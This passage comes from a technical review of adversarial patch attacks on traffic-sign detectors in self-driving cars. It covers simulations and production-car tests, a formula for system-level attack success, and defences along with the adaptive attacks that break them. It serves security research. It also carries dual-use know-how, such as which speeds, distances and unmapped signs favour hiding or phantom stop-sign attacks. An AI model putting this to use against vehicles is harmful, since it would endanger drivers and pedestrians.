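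Neither change achieved this alone. The more realistic mix of sizes raised violations by 20 points, and the restriction to the critical range raised them by 28.

Slower cars were safer because they could detect the sign later and still stop. At 35 mph the car had to begin braking about 20 m away, and the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 m. At 25 mph the car could wait until about 10 m, and the same pattern hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m. The attack caused no violations at 25 mph until the researchers added a term that favors smooth patterns, and even then only one run in ten ended in a violation.

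These results also show that an average over frames can rank an attack that causes no violations above one that does. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in 62.3% of frames and made the car run it in most trials at 30 and 35 mph. The original RP2, which targeted a different detector, hid the sign in 71.2% of frames but caused no violations.

The outcome also depended on the rest of the car. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE test on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three trackers and two braking rates. The table gives the share of runs with a violation.

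| Tracker | Original, 3.4 m/s² | Original, 6 m/s² | Redesigned, 3.4 m/s² | Redesigned, 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (drops a sign after 6 misses) | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Autoware.AI (5 misses) | 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Research tracker (40 misses) | about 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The original attack was harmless only to a car that braked hard. A car that brakes gently has to register the sign from much farther away, where the attack works better. The differences between the trackers in the first column may be chance, since each figure comes from only ten runs. But waiting for 40 misses before dropping a sign clearly gave no protection against the redesigned attack, probably because the wait helps only once the tracker has listed the sign, and this attack usually kept it off the list.

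At least one hiding attack caused collisions in simulation even before it was redesigned. Wang and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian in a shirt with an adversarial pattern published in 2020. The original shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs, and a redesigned one in 82%.

These were white-box attacks in a simulator, and the researchers named commercial systems as the next thing to test.

### Four production cars

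Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the same group at the University of California, Irvine, next tested hiding attacks on four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They had agreed with the makers not to reveal which car gave which result, so they called the cars C1 to C4.

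C1 recognized stop signs, C3 and C4 recognized speed limits, and C2 recognized both, so the researchers had five functions to attack. They used RP2, SIB and FTE because these were the only hiding attacks that had transferred to other models in physical tests. They built each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and ran each of the 30 combinations of function, attack and substitute three times.

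The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each run began about 50 m from the sign, too far for any of the cars to detect it, and the car approached at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign just after passing it, when the new limit begins. The tests didn't examine whether any car would brake. All the cars displayed ordinary signs correctly every time.

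| Function | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
| C2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| C2, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C3, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4, speed limit | 6 | 0 |

The two successful combinations were RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5, and both worked in all three runs. The other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for their attacks on other models.

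An attack's success in its original paper didn't predict whether it would work in these tests. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled a production car in its original study, yet it failed against all four cars. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but hid the stop sign from C2 every time. None of the original teams had released code, so the researchers had to rebuild all three attacks. Under the original test conditions, their versions did about as well as the originals or better.

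The 6.7% and 51.6% figures are less comparable than they look, because 51.6% is a share of frames and 6.7% is the share of combinations in which the car never displayed the sign. Three runs are also weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that worked half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. The overall pattern is much firmer, because 84 failures in a row would have been extremely unlikely if the 28 failed combinations had typically worked even 10% of the time.

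Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. They listed the fifth brand only to disguise which four they had tested.

### Signs that a car remembers

While testing C2, the researchers noticed that it kept displaying a stop sign until it had passed the sign. To find out how long the cars stored a detected sign, they parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, removed it and waited up to a minute. Then they drove past the spot where the sign had been.

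C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even after 60 seconds, and treated it as still present. C1 had dropped it every time, even after 20 seconds. An ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for at most three seconds, so it can't explain the behavior of the other three cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues call the design spatial memorization because the car stores the sign with its position and clears it only after driving past that position.

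This is sensible driving behavior, because a stop sign still applies when a truck blocks it from view for several seconds. It also makes hiding a sign much harder. The car remembers a sign after one second of clear detection anywhere on the approach, so the attack must work at every moment until the car has passed. The same design makes appearing attacks easier, because the car also remembers a false sign that it detects for a second.

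### From single frames to the whole approach

Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Researchers can use them to estimate the system-level success rate from model-level measurements, without needing a fleet of cars.

Let $d$ be the distance from which the system can detect an ordinary sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest time in which it can memorize a sign. The car travels $vt$ in that time, so the approach contains

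$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

segments, each of which gives the car one chance to memorize the sign. Suppose the attack succeeds in segment $j$ with probability $f_j$, independently of the other segments. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, so its chance is the product $f_1 f_2 \cdots f_m$. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in all of them, so its chance is $1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_m)$.

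Researchers usually measure success over fixed stretches of road, such as 5 m, which don't match these segments. If there are $n$ stretches, each contains $m/n$ segments, and its measured rate $f_i$ has to count that many times:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

If a vehicle's approach is divided into five segments and an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each, the model-level success rate is 50% whether the attack hides a sign or creates one. At the system level, a hiding attack must succeed in all five segments, which has a probability of $0.5^5$, or 3.1%. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one, which has a probability of $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%. When both attacks have the same success rate in every segment, the appearing attack always has at least as good a chance, because succeeding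 in every segment includes succeeding in one.

The measured rates for RP2 against YOLOv2 make a more realistic example. Over the last 30 m, in stretches of 5 m starting at the sign, the attack hid the sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames, a mean of 56.8%. A car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) that needs one second to memorize a sign has 2.24 segments in 30 m, so the exponent is 0.37:

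$$\text{SysHA} = (0.418 \times 0.100 \times 0.238 \times 0.654 \times 0.999 \times 1)^{0.37} \approx 0.15$$

If the car needs only half a second to memorize the sign, it has twice as many chances to do so, and the attack's success rate falls to about 2%. The distance range where the attack is weakest lowers its success rate most. With a one-second memory time, the 10% rate between 5 and 10 m alone reduces the attack's chance of success to 42%.

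Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged the system-level success rate over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory times of up to one second, and got 6.6% for RP2. SIB's rate fell from 87.1% of frames to 45.1% at the system level, and FTE's fell from 47.5% to 5.2%. When they tried the three attacks on six detectors that the attacks hadn't targeted, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

SysHA has a practical advantage over the average because the average depends on how far away the measurements begin. For the same RP2 videos, the average is 71.2% over 45 m, 56.8% over 30 m and 35% over the last 20 m, the only part in which YOLOv2 can find an ordinary sign. SysHA is 15% in all three cases, because the rate beyond 20 m is 100%, which multiplies the result by one.

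However, the formula does not predict whether a car will stop. It counts a detection 5 m from the sign as a failed attack, since the dashboard would then display the sign, but a car at 30 mph can't stop in 5 m. To estimate missed stops, the product should include only the stretches beyond the braking distance. For RP2 at 30 mph, counting only the stretches beyond 15 m raises the result from 15% to 85%. The same calculation gives 87% for an unaltered sign, because YOLOv2 so rarely detects one from that far away. A car with this detector would often run unaltered stop signs at 30 mph, so the 2023 simulations left that setting out of the comparison.

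The assumption of independence is also rough. A pattern that works in one segment will often work in the next, since the light and the angle have hardly changed, so the true chance of hiding a sign is higher than the product. Treating each segment as a single coin toss instead makes the product too high. If the attack hides the sign in half the frames, a camera that takes 20 frames a second still detects it in about ten of them, which may be more than enough for the vehicle to store the sign in memory.

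### How well memory explains the failures

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks failed on production cars, but their results only partly support this.

The attacks fooled only C2, which had spatial memorization. C1 had none, yet it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. If memory had been the main protection, C1 should have been the easier target. Since C2 can memorize a stop sign within a second, the two successful attacks must have hidden the sign from it almost continuously, three times in a row. That suggests that C2's stop-sign model happened to share weaknesses with the substitute detectors and that C1's didn't. The researchers note that C2's stop-sign recognition was more vulnerable than the academic models. They couldn't determine why without access to its software, but they mention outdated model designs and tuning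 to avoid false alarms as possible causes.

The low speed of the tests also favored the cars. According to the formula, a slower car has more chances to memorize a sign. With a one-second memory time, a car has 2.24 segments in 30 m at 30 mph and 13.4 at 5 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of success in each segment would hide the sign in 79% of approaches at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. Some attacks that failed on the parking roof might therefore have worked on a road. This applies to the cars with memory and, to a lesser extent, to C1, whose camera also had six times as many frames in which to find the sign at 5 mph as it would have had at 30 mph.

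The researchers cite the similarity between the 12.6% that SysHA gives for transfer attacks and the 6.7% they found on the cars as support. But they calculated the 12.6% for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The formula would give a lower figure at 5 mph, so the similarity is partly a coincidence of the test conditions.

Memory could still explain many of the failed attacks on speed limit signs, because all three cars that read those signs had it. Distinguishing this from a failure of the attack to transfer would require recording what the car's model detects in each frame. Memory would be the explanation if the model missed the sign in most frames and the car displayed it anyway, while detection throughout would mean the attack didn't transfer. Maps played no part, since no map includes a temporary sign on a parking roof.

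Nobody has yet measured how memory affects the third kind of attack, in which the car reads a stop sign as something else. Wang, Xie and colleagues reason that the result depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the first reading stays, the attack only has to succeed far from the sign, when the car first detects it. If later readings replace it, a speed limit would depend on the last reading before the car passes the sign. With a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternate on the dashboard.

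### False signs and the time they need

According to the formulas, appearing attacks should do well on cars with memory. SIB includes one hiding attack and one appearing attack. Against the detector SIB was designed for, the hiding attack was about three times as effective when measured frame by frame. At the system level, however, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. The gap was wider against other detectors, at 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

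*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested the prediction on two production cars in 2025. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that looked like street art or logos but that a detector would read as a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. They didn't use stop signs because one of the cars couldn't read them. They drove each car past the printed pictures ten times in each position, moving it away after every run to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign to the driver in 97% of runs, but the study doesn't report that either car slowed down.

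The team tested stop signs in a simulator, where their picture made the car stop in all ten runs. Three earlier appearing attacks, including SIB, never made it stop. In outdoor tests, the detector recognized SIB's false sign only from about 15 m away, but recognized the new picture from as far as 30 m. A moment of success is therefore not always enough for an appearing attack, because it has to come while the car still has time to stop. Similarly, a hiding attack has to last until it is too late for the car to stop.

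In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found that a false sign may also have to last. They simulated pedestrians wearing shirts printed with a red flower, altered so that a detector would mistake it for a stop sign. Because a shirt is much smaller than a sign, they also split the picture between two pedestrians who lined up from the camera's viewpoint. They attacked SimLingo, a driving model that describes the scene in words and then steers. Of 27 available driving agents, it was the only one that reliably stopped for stop signs and drove on when there were none.

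One pedestrian never made the car stop, although the model reported stop signs more often than pedestrians. Two people standing still also never made it stop. When the two walked along with the car and stayed in its view, it came to a full stop in five of ten runs. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that an error has to persist before it affects the driving. This would make sense for a system without spatial memorization.

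The altered picture may have contributed little. The car stopped in three of ten runs when two walkers wore shirts with the unaltered flower, and once when two wore plain shirts. With so few runs, the difference between those three stops and the five with the altered picture could easily be chance. The researchers had also removed a stop sign from the test junction, and the model sometimes falsely detected one there with nobody in sight.

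### Measurements on small vehicles

Testing attacks on full-size cars is expensive and dangerous, so some groups use small ones. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures adapted to the camera of a Quanser QCar, a model car for research. They attached printed patches to a stop sign and recorded the detector's confidence from five distances between 0.3 and 0.9 m.

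At 0.3 m, the detector gave the ordinary sign a confidence of 0.78, and the largest patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36. At 0.9 m, the same patches lowered the confidence by about 0.01 at most, though the patch should still have filled around 1.6% of the picture. That is several times the share that a whole stop sign 15 m away fills in a typical car camera's view, so an attack that fades this early would not affect a car that has to decide whether to stop when it is 15 m from the sign.

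D'Urso and colleagues also tested plain white and black squares of the same sizes, a comparison that most earlier studies lacked. At 0.3 m the large squares lowered the detector's confidence by 0.27 and 0.23, so most of the effect came from covering part of the sign. At 0.6 m the black square lowered it more than any of the adversarial patches did. The car was stationary throughout, and the researchers have not yet connected the detector to the brakes.

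*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used moving vehicles and cites the 2023 simulations as a reason for doing so. Its small robots followed a track without stop signs at 1 to 2 m/s. The researchers ran each attack ten times, and each run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. They measured how far the steering command differed from normal, in the controller's own units, and how much the attack slowed the computer.

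Rewriting the model's output before it reached the motors changed the steering most, by 0.72, and took almost no computing time. A projector that cast false lane lines on the floor changed it by 0.27. A repeated-step version of the gradient attack changed it by 0.42, but the researchers computed it on the robot itself, which made processing each frame about 35 times slower. A printed pattern at the roadside couldn't cause that slowdown, so this result doesn't show what such a pattern would do.

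Delaying or discarding camera frames cut the frame rate by about 75% but barely affected steering on a track. This could matter more for a car approaching a stop sign, because a tracker needs a set number of detections, which take longer to collect at a lower frame rate. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, a car travels 2.7 m while collecting the four detections that Apollo's tracker needs to add a sign. At five frames a second it travels 10.7 m, which is more than the margin YOLOv3 leaves before the car has to brake.

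## Defences for sign recognition and how they fare against informed attackers

Most attacks failed on the four production cars, but the attackers had built their patterns on substitute detectors. A defense also has to work against someone who has the car's model and knows how the defense operates. Attacks designed with that knowledge, called adaptive attacks, have defeated many defenses that did well in their first tests.

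### Training on attacked signs

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the right answer for each attacked image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training of the model's parameters $\theta$ on the attacked images. Training is slower because every step has to begin with an attack, but the finished model runs as fast as before.

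*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) describes adversarial training for German traffic signs in which the simulated attacker moves the patch to where it does the most harm. This protected better than training with randomly placed patches. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) proposes changing the signs as well, so that a classifier can still tell them apart with a patch in place. That could help every car, but road authorities would have to replace their signs.

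Detectors are harder than classifiers to train against adversarial patches. A sign can appear anywhere in a street scene, and *IPG* (2025) points out that there are so many possible patch positions that computing a new patch for every training step is impractical.

The protection is also narrow. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, trained a detector on attacked stop signs and tested it on other objects. Attacks on stop signs succeeded in 9% to 19% of images, but attacks on cars succeeded in 50% to 61%. For pedestrians, the training barely affected one of the two attacks and made the other slightly more successful. The detector also did less well when a faint pattern covered the whole stop sign, because it had trained on solid patches.

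Even the stop-sign figures may be too favorable, because the researchers computed the patches on an undefended detector. An informed attacker would compute them on the trained one.

### Finding the patch and removing it

Patch removal leaves the model alone and cleans the image first. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) relies on the observation that pixel values change more sharply inside an adversarial patch than elsewhere. It measures this sharpness, $g(x)$, at every pixel and suppresses the sharpest areas:

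$$\hat{x} = x \odot \big(1-\lambda\, g(x)\big)$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Another early method, digital watermarking, masks the areas that most influence the classifier's answer. In an ordinary picture those areas are usually the object itself, and in *Local Gradients Smoothing*'s tests, watermarking lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 22.8%.

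Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, broke both methods with an adaptive attack, which included the cleaning step in its search for a patch. For smoothing, they computed the gradient through the smoothing formula, so the search favored patches that survived it. The masking step in digital watermarking has no usable gradient, so they computed the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. Their patches covered 2% of the image and sat in a corner. With smoothing, the classifier was right 78% of the time against an ordinary attack and 14% against the adaptive one. With digital watermarking, the figures were 56% and 13%.

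Many later methods use a second model to find the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defenses on images of pedestrians. The three best raised average precision, which reflects both missed people and false detections, from 31 to about 76 out of 100. However, adaptive attacks could bypass many of the defenses. SAC, which trains a model to outline patches, was among the easiest to defeat.

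The PAD method resisted attacks better. It uses a large segmentation model, and attackers have trouble computing a useful gradient through it. However, PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, and a car at 30 mph travels 400 m in that time. In physical tests, it also tended to mistake people for patches. Its resistance may not last, because an effective patch may exist even if it is hard to find.

Zheng and colleagues found that defenses are more robust when they look for something the patch needs to work. Jedi, for example, looks for areas with unusually high randomness. An attacker can make a patch less random, but that also makes it less effective.

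Natural-looking patches got past most defenses, but they were poor at hiding people. Before any defense was applied, the detector's average precision was 71 to 73 against these patches, compared with 34 to 44 against the conspicuous patches in the same test.

### Defenses with a guarantee

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result. Chiang and colleagues built the first one for patches. For each possible patch position, their method computes the range of scores the classifier could produce if the pixels inside the patch took any values from black to white. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest, no patch in that position can cause an error. Even a 32-by-32-pixel image can have over a thousand positions to check.

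*PatchCleanser* (2021) gives a guarantee for any image classifier by covering parts of the image with a set of masks, placed so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The classifier labels the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer. If they don't, the program takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the minority label never changes, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, the majority label is the answer.

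PatchCleanser guarantees a correct label for an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. The guarantee holds when an attacker adds one patch of up to the assumed size, whatever the patch shows and wherever it is.

The proof relies on one mask covering the patch, so the classifier gives the correct label with that mask, alone or combined with any other. If all the single-mask labels agree, they must be correct. The defence rejects a wrong minority label because adding the covering mask changes it to the correct one. If the majority label is wrong, the covering mask gives a correct minority label that no second mask can change, so the defence returns that label. The proof doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so the guarantee also holds against adaptive attacks.

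The assumed patch size determines how much of the image the masks hide. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), masks spaced $s$ pixels apart need a width of at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

to cover any patch up to $p$ pixels wide. With a 5-pixel patch and a spacing of 5, each mask is 9 pixels wide and hides 8% of a 32 by 32 image. Doubling the patch's width makes each mask 14 pixels wide, and two of them can then hide 38% of the image.

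*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser could guarantee the right label for 62.1% of images in a standard collection of everyday photographs, against a patch covering 2% of the image. Traffic signs are harder because many differ only in a small symbol at the center. Saxena, Verma and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with two normally trained classifiers in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), and could guarantee the right label for only 1.7% and 4.8% of German sign images. With one classifier, they could not guarantee the label of any of the 651 speed limit signs, because a mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

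They then trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of these masks, half the time choosing one mask from the middle of the grid. This raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%. For the better classifier, accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The method uses 36 masks, so certifying an image takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each mask and each pair of masks.

The guarantee covers a single square patch of up to 2.4% of the image, or about 12 cm wide on a 75 cm sign that fills the image. McAfee's two-inch piece of tape would fit inside it, but a full-size poster, a ring along the border or two stickers far apart would not. Saxena and colleagues used cropped signs, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attack that stops the detector from finding the sign at all. Certification also requires the clean image and its correct label, so a car on the road can't tell whether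 the sign ahead is one of the 60%.

Some certified methods guarantee only a warning, so the car would still have to decide how to respond. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests such methods on traffic signs with a patch covering 2% of the image.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended masking to detectors. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines on the image, covers the part on one side of each line, and runs the detector on the rest. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side free of it. For a certified object, ObjectSeeker always outputs a correctly labelled box that covers at least a set fraction of the object. The defence doesn't require the patch's size to run, but each certificate assumes a single patch with a stated size, shape and set of possible positions.

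Running the detector on many partial images works poorly when the patch is on the sign itself. If the patch covers the center of the sign, any partial image without the patch contains less than half of the sign. Wu and colleagues also found that the method takes 96.6 times as long as running the detector once. On the vehicle computer they used, each frame takes about 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 19 m.

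### AdROD: new detectors for every frame

AdROD, the defense that Wu and colleagues developed, keeps changing the detector so that an attacker never has the one in use. A small network turns random numbers into adjustments to a standard detector, YOLO-small:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

$\Theta$ holds the original weights of one layer, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product adjusts them. Generating thin matrices instead of whole layers cuts the generating network from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. Each generated detector also shuffles the pixels within 4-by-4 blocks in its own way, so each one processes a different version of the same patch. Training adapts each detector to its own shuffling. Wu and colleagues trained the system only on ordinary images, so it doesn't depend on examples of known attacks.

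Combining varied weights with shuffling protected the detector much better than either did separately. An attack on stop signs succeeded in 72.8% of images against the original detector, 61.3% with varied weights alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone and 19.5% with both.

AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors on every frame and compares their scores. A patch rarely hides a sign from all ten, so the scores for an attacked sign vary widely, while the scores for a false detection tend to be similar. AdROD-I keeps the confident detections and the ten uncertain ones whose scores vary most, and combines them with the original detector's results.

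AdROD-II runs only the original detector and a tracker until something disappears suddenly. An object the car is leaving behind normally shrinks or slides out of view gradually. If a tracked object instead vanishes suddenly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II runs generated detectors one at a time until one finds it again.

The table gives the share of stop-sign images in which each of four attacks succeeded, and each defense's running time relative to the plain detector. SysAdv is the attack researchers redesigned in 2023 around the braking distance. The smooth version avoids sharp changes between pixels.

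| Defense | RP2 | FTE | SysAdv | Smooth SysAdv | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 85.1% | 72.8% | 37.5% | 1 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 49.0% | 64.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 1.1 |
| SAC | 70.1% | 85.1% | 72.8% | 37.5% | 5.6 |
| ObjectSeeker | 60.2% | 75.9% | 65.1% | 28.7% | 96.6 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 15.3% | 18.7% | 19.0% | 9.3% | 1 |
| AdROD-I | 18.0% | 21.8% | 19.5% | 15.3% | 13.1 |

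For stop signs alone, adversarial training did slightly better than AdROD-I and added no running time. AdROD-I has the advantage of also defending against attacks on cars, which it cut to between 25% and 29%.

AdROD-I is much slower than the plain detector. On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, its ensemble of ten processes 5.4 frames per second, compared with 66.9 for the plain detector. At 5.4 frames per second, a car at 30 mph travels 2.5 m between frames. AdROD-II runs at about the plain detector's speed until it detects a disappearance, and it averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack.

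Wu and colleagues drove a camera toward a stop sign with a printed SysAdv patch, starting 20 m away. The patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. Against the undefended detector, it had no effect beyond 12 m, but succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in all frames between 8 and 4 m. A car at 30 mph would need to start braking before the patch took effect, so this test shows that AdROD can recover a hidden sign but not that it would prevent a missed stop at that speed. In a separate test with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller, attacks succeeded in 72% to 76% of frames without AdROD and still succeeded in 22% to 35% with it.

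### Whether the simulated car stops

Wu and colleagues simulated a car approaching an attacked stop sign to test whether it would stop. The car began to slow after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. They called the result a safe stop if the car halted before the line, a marginal stop if it halted on the line or slightly past it, and a missed stop if it never confirmed the sign and didn't brake.

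With an ordinary sign, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, with or without AdROD. With the attacked sign, the undefended car's performance dropped rapidly as its speed rose. AdROD-I missed no stops at speeds up to 40 km/h. AdROD-II missed none up to 35 km/h, but at 40 km/h it rarely missed one because the car sometimes had too few frames to establish a track before the sign vanished.

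At 20 to 35 km/h, AdROD-II stopped slightly farther from the line than AdROD-I because it followed the sign continuously once it had started its extra detectors. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I stopped earlier because it didn't have to wait for three missed frames.

These simulations processed 20 frames a second, more than either mode processed under attack on the Jetson, so the researchers repeated them at lower rates. At 40 km/h and 5 to 10 frames a second, AdROD-I again missed no stops, but AdROD-II missed more. The top speed tested, 40 km/h (about 25 mph), was the lowest of the three speeds in the 2023 simulations, where attacks generally worked better on faster cars.

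### An attacker who knows AdROD's design

Wu and colleagues next tested an attacker who knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers it draws while driving. The attacker could generate similar detectors and look for one patch that fooled them all. The best such patch succeeded in 25.7% of images against AdROD-I, compared with 19.5% for a patch designed without considering the defense. The researchers also added a term to the attack that penalized disagreement among the detectors, to keep AdROD-I from noticing the attacked sign. This made the patches less effective because hiding the sign conflicted with making the detectors agree.

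The modest increase is encouraging but doesn't prove that stronger attacks are impossible. Patches designed on ten generated detectors were weaker than those designed on two, even against the original detector, which the attacker also targeted. Against that detector, they succeeded in 22% to 33% of images instead of about 62%. The search evidently failed to find a good patch, and a longer or better search might succeed. The simulated drives didn't include an adaptive patch.

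AdROD-II has a more obvious weakness, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Its extra detectors start only when the tracker loses a sign, so they never start if a patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into range. The redesigned attacks of 2023 usually kept the sign off the tracker's list in this way. Wu and colleagues suggest running the extra detectors periodically as a fallback.

### Hidden signs and false ones

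An attacked stop sign and a red advertisement can both get a low score from a detector. A car that accepts lower scores will detect more attacked signs, but it will also brake for more things that aren't stop signs. Accepting a sign that any one of several detectors reports has a similar effect. If each of ten detectors independently reports a false stop sign in 1% of frames, the car will accept a false one in $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of frames.

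Wu and colleagues found that accepting every detection from any of the ten lowered a standard accuracy score on ordinary images from 0.562 to 0.424. AdROD-I used disagreement to choose among the uncertain detections, which raised the score to 0.541 without losing protection.

Small error rates still matter, because almost all driving happens without an attack. At 20 frames a second, a detector processes 72,000 frames an hour, so one false stop sign per 10,000 frames means about seven an hour. Requiring detections in several frames removes most brief errors, but each extra frame delays braking for real signs. Spatial memorization can make false detections last longer, since a car that remembers every sign it detects also remembers false ones. AdROD doesn't address phantom signs or other appearing attacks.

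### Comparing cameras and moments

Some defences check for contradictions between sensors or between successive images. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, developed one for end-to-end driving models after testing three camera attacks on Transfuser and Interfuser. One attack imitated sound waves that disturb a camera's stabilizer and blur the image, another made small digital changes that create ghost objects, and the third imitated electromagnetic interference that leaves colored strips. The researchers applied each attack to every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame on a single simulated route of 1,130 m with heavy traffic.

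Without an attack, neither model committed an infraction. The table adds up the infractions under attack.

| Attack | Runs per model | Transfuser: collisions | Transfuser: red lights run | Interfuser: collisions | Interfuser: red lights run | Stop signs run by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ghost objects | 6 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Interference | 9 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

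Transfuser did worst when every frame was blurred. It had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. The absence of stop-sign violations is weak evidence of safety at stop signs, because every run used the same route. Chance also had a large effect on the results. With the strongest interference, Transfuser had no collisions when the attack hit every fourth frame but three when it hit every eleventh.

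Transfuser crashed even though it also used lidar, which the attacks did not alter. A second sensor helps only if the software relies on it when the camera fails. Interfuser had far fewer collisions, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a separate safety controller that limits its actions. This caution also made Interfuser stop needlessly, and even without an attack it ran out of time after completing 74% of the route.

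Sahu and colleagues' detector, AD², compares overlapping views from three cameras across two successive moments. It takes 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics card and classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. Although it raised no false alarms on the 1,780 samples without an attack, its true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 600, or two a minute at 20 frames a second. They trained it on the same three attacks that appear in the test samples and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

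AD² is unlikely to detect a sticker on a stop sign. Interference with a camera can make its image inconsistent with the other cameras' images or with its own previous frame, but a sticker is a real object, so it looks consistent across cameras and frames as the car approaches.

A second camera can help by viewing the sign from another angle. Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car at 85 km/h that detected an altered stop sign too late and stopped about 10 m beyond it. When a side camera could also trigger full braking, the car stopped 3 m before the sign. Calculating the braking force from the car's speed and distance, instead of using a fixed force, also prevented the overshoot. The researchers didn't test a pattern designed to fool both cameras, and adjusting the braking force helps only if the car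 detects the sign while it still has room to stop.

### What a map of stop signs solves

If a map lists a stop sign at a junction, the car can start braking before the sign comes into view, regardless of what an attacker has done to the sign. Checking the map takes almost no computing time, and knowing about the check doesn't help an attacker design a better pattern.

The benefit of checking the camera against a map depends on what the car does when the two disagree. If it stops only when both show a sign, an attacker can make it drive on by hiding the sign from the camera. If it stops when either shows one, hiding a mapped sign doesn't work. But the car will then also stop for a projected sign, or at a junction where workers have removed a sign that is still on the map, and drivers behind it won't expect it to stop.

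A map can't help with a sign it doesn't contain. Road crews put up temporary stop signs, crossing guards hold portable ones, and new permanent signs are missing until the next map update. The car depends on its camera to detect all of these.

An attacker who knows which stop signs are missing from a vehicle's map can target those signs. Suppose the map lacks 1% of stop signs, and a pattern makes the camera miss a sign on half of all approaches. The attack would work about 0.5% of the time on a randomly chosen sign, but half the time on a sign the attacker knows is missing from the map.

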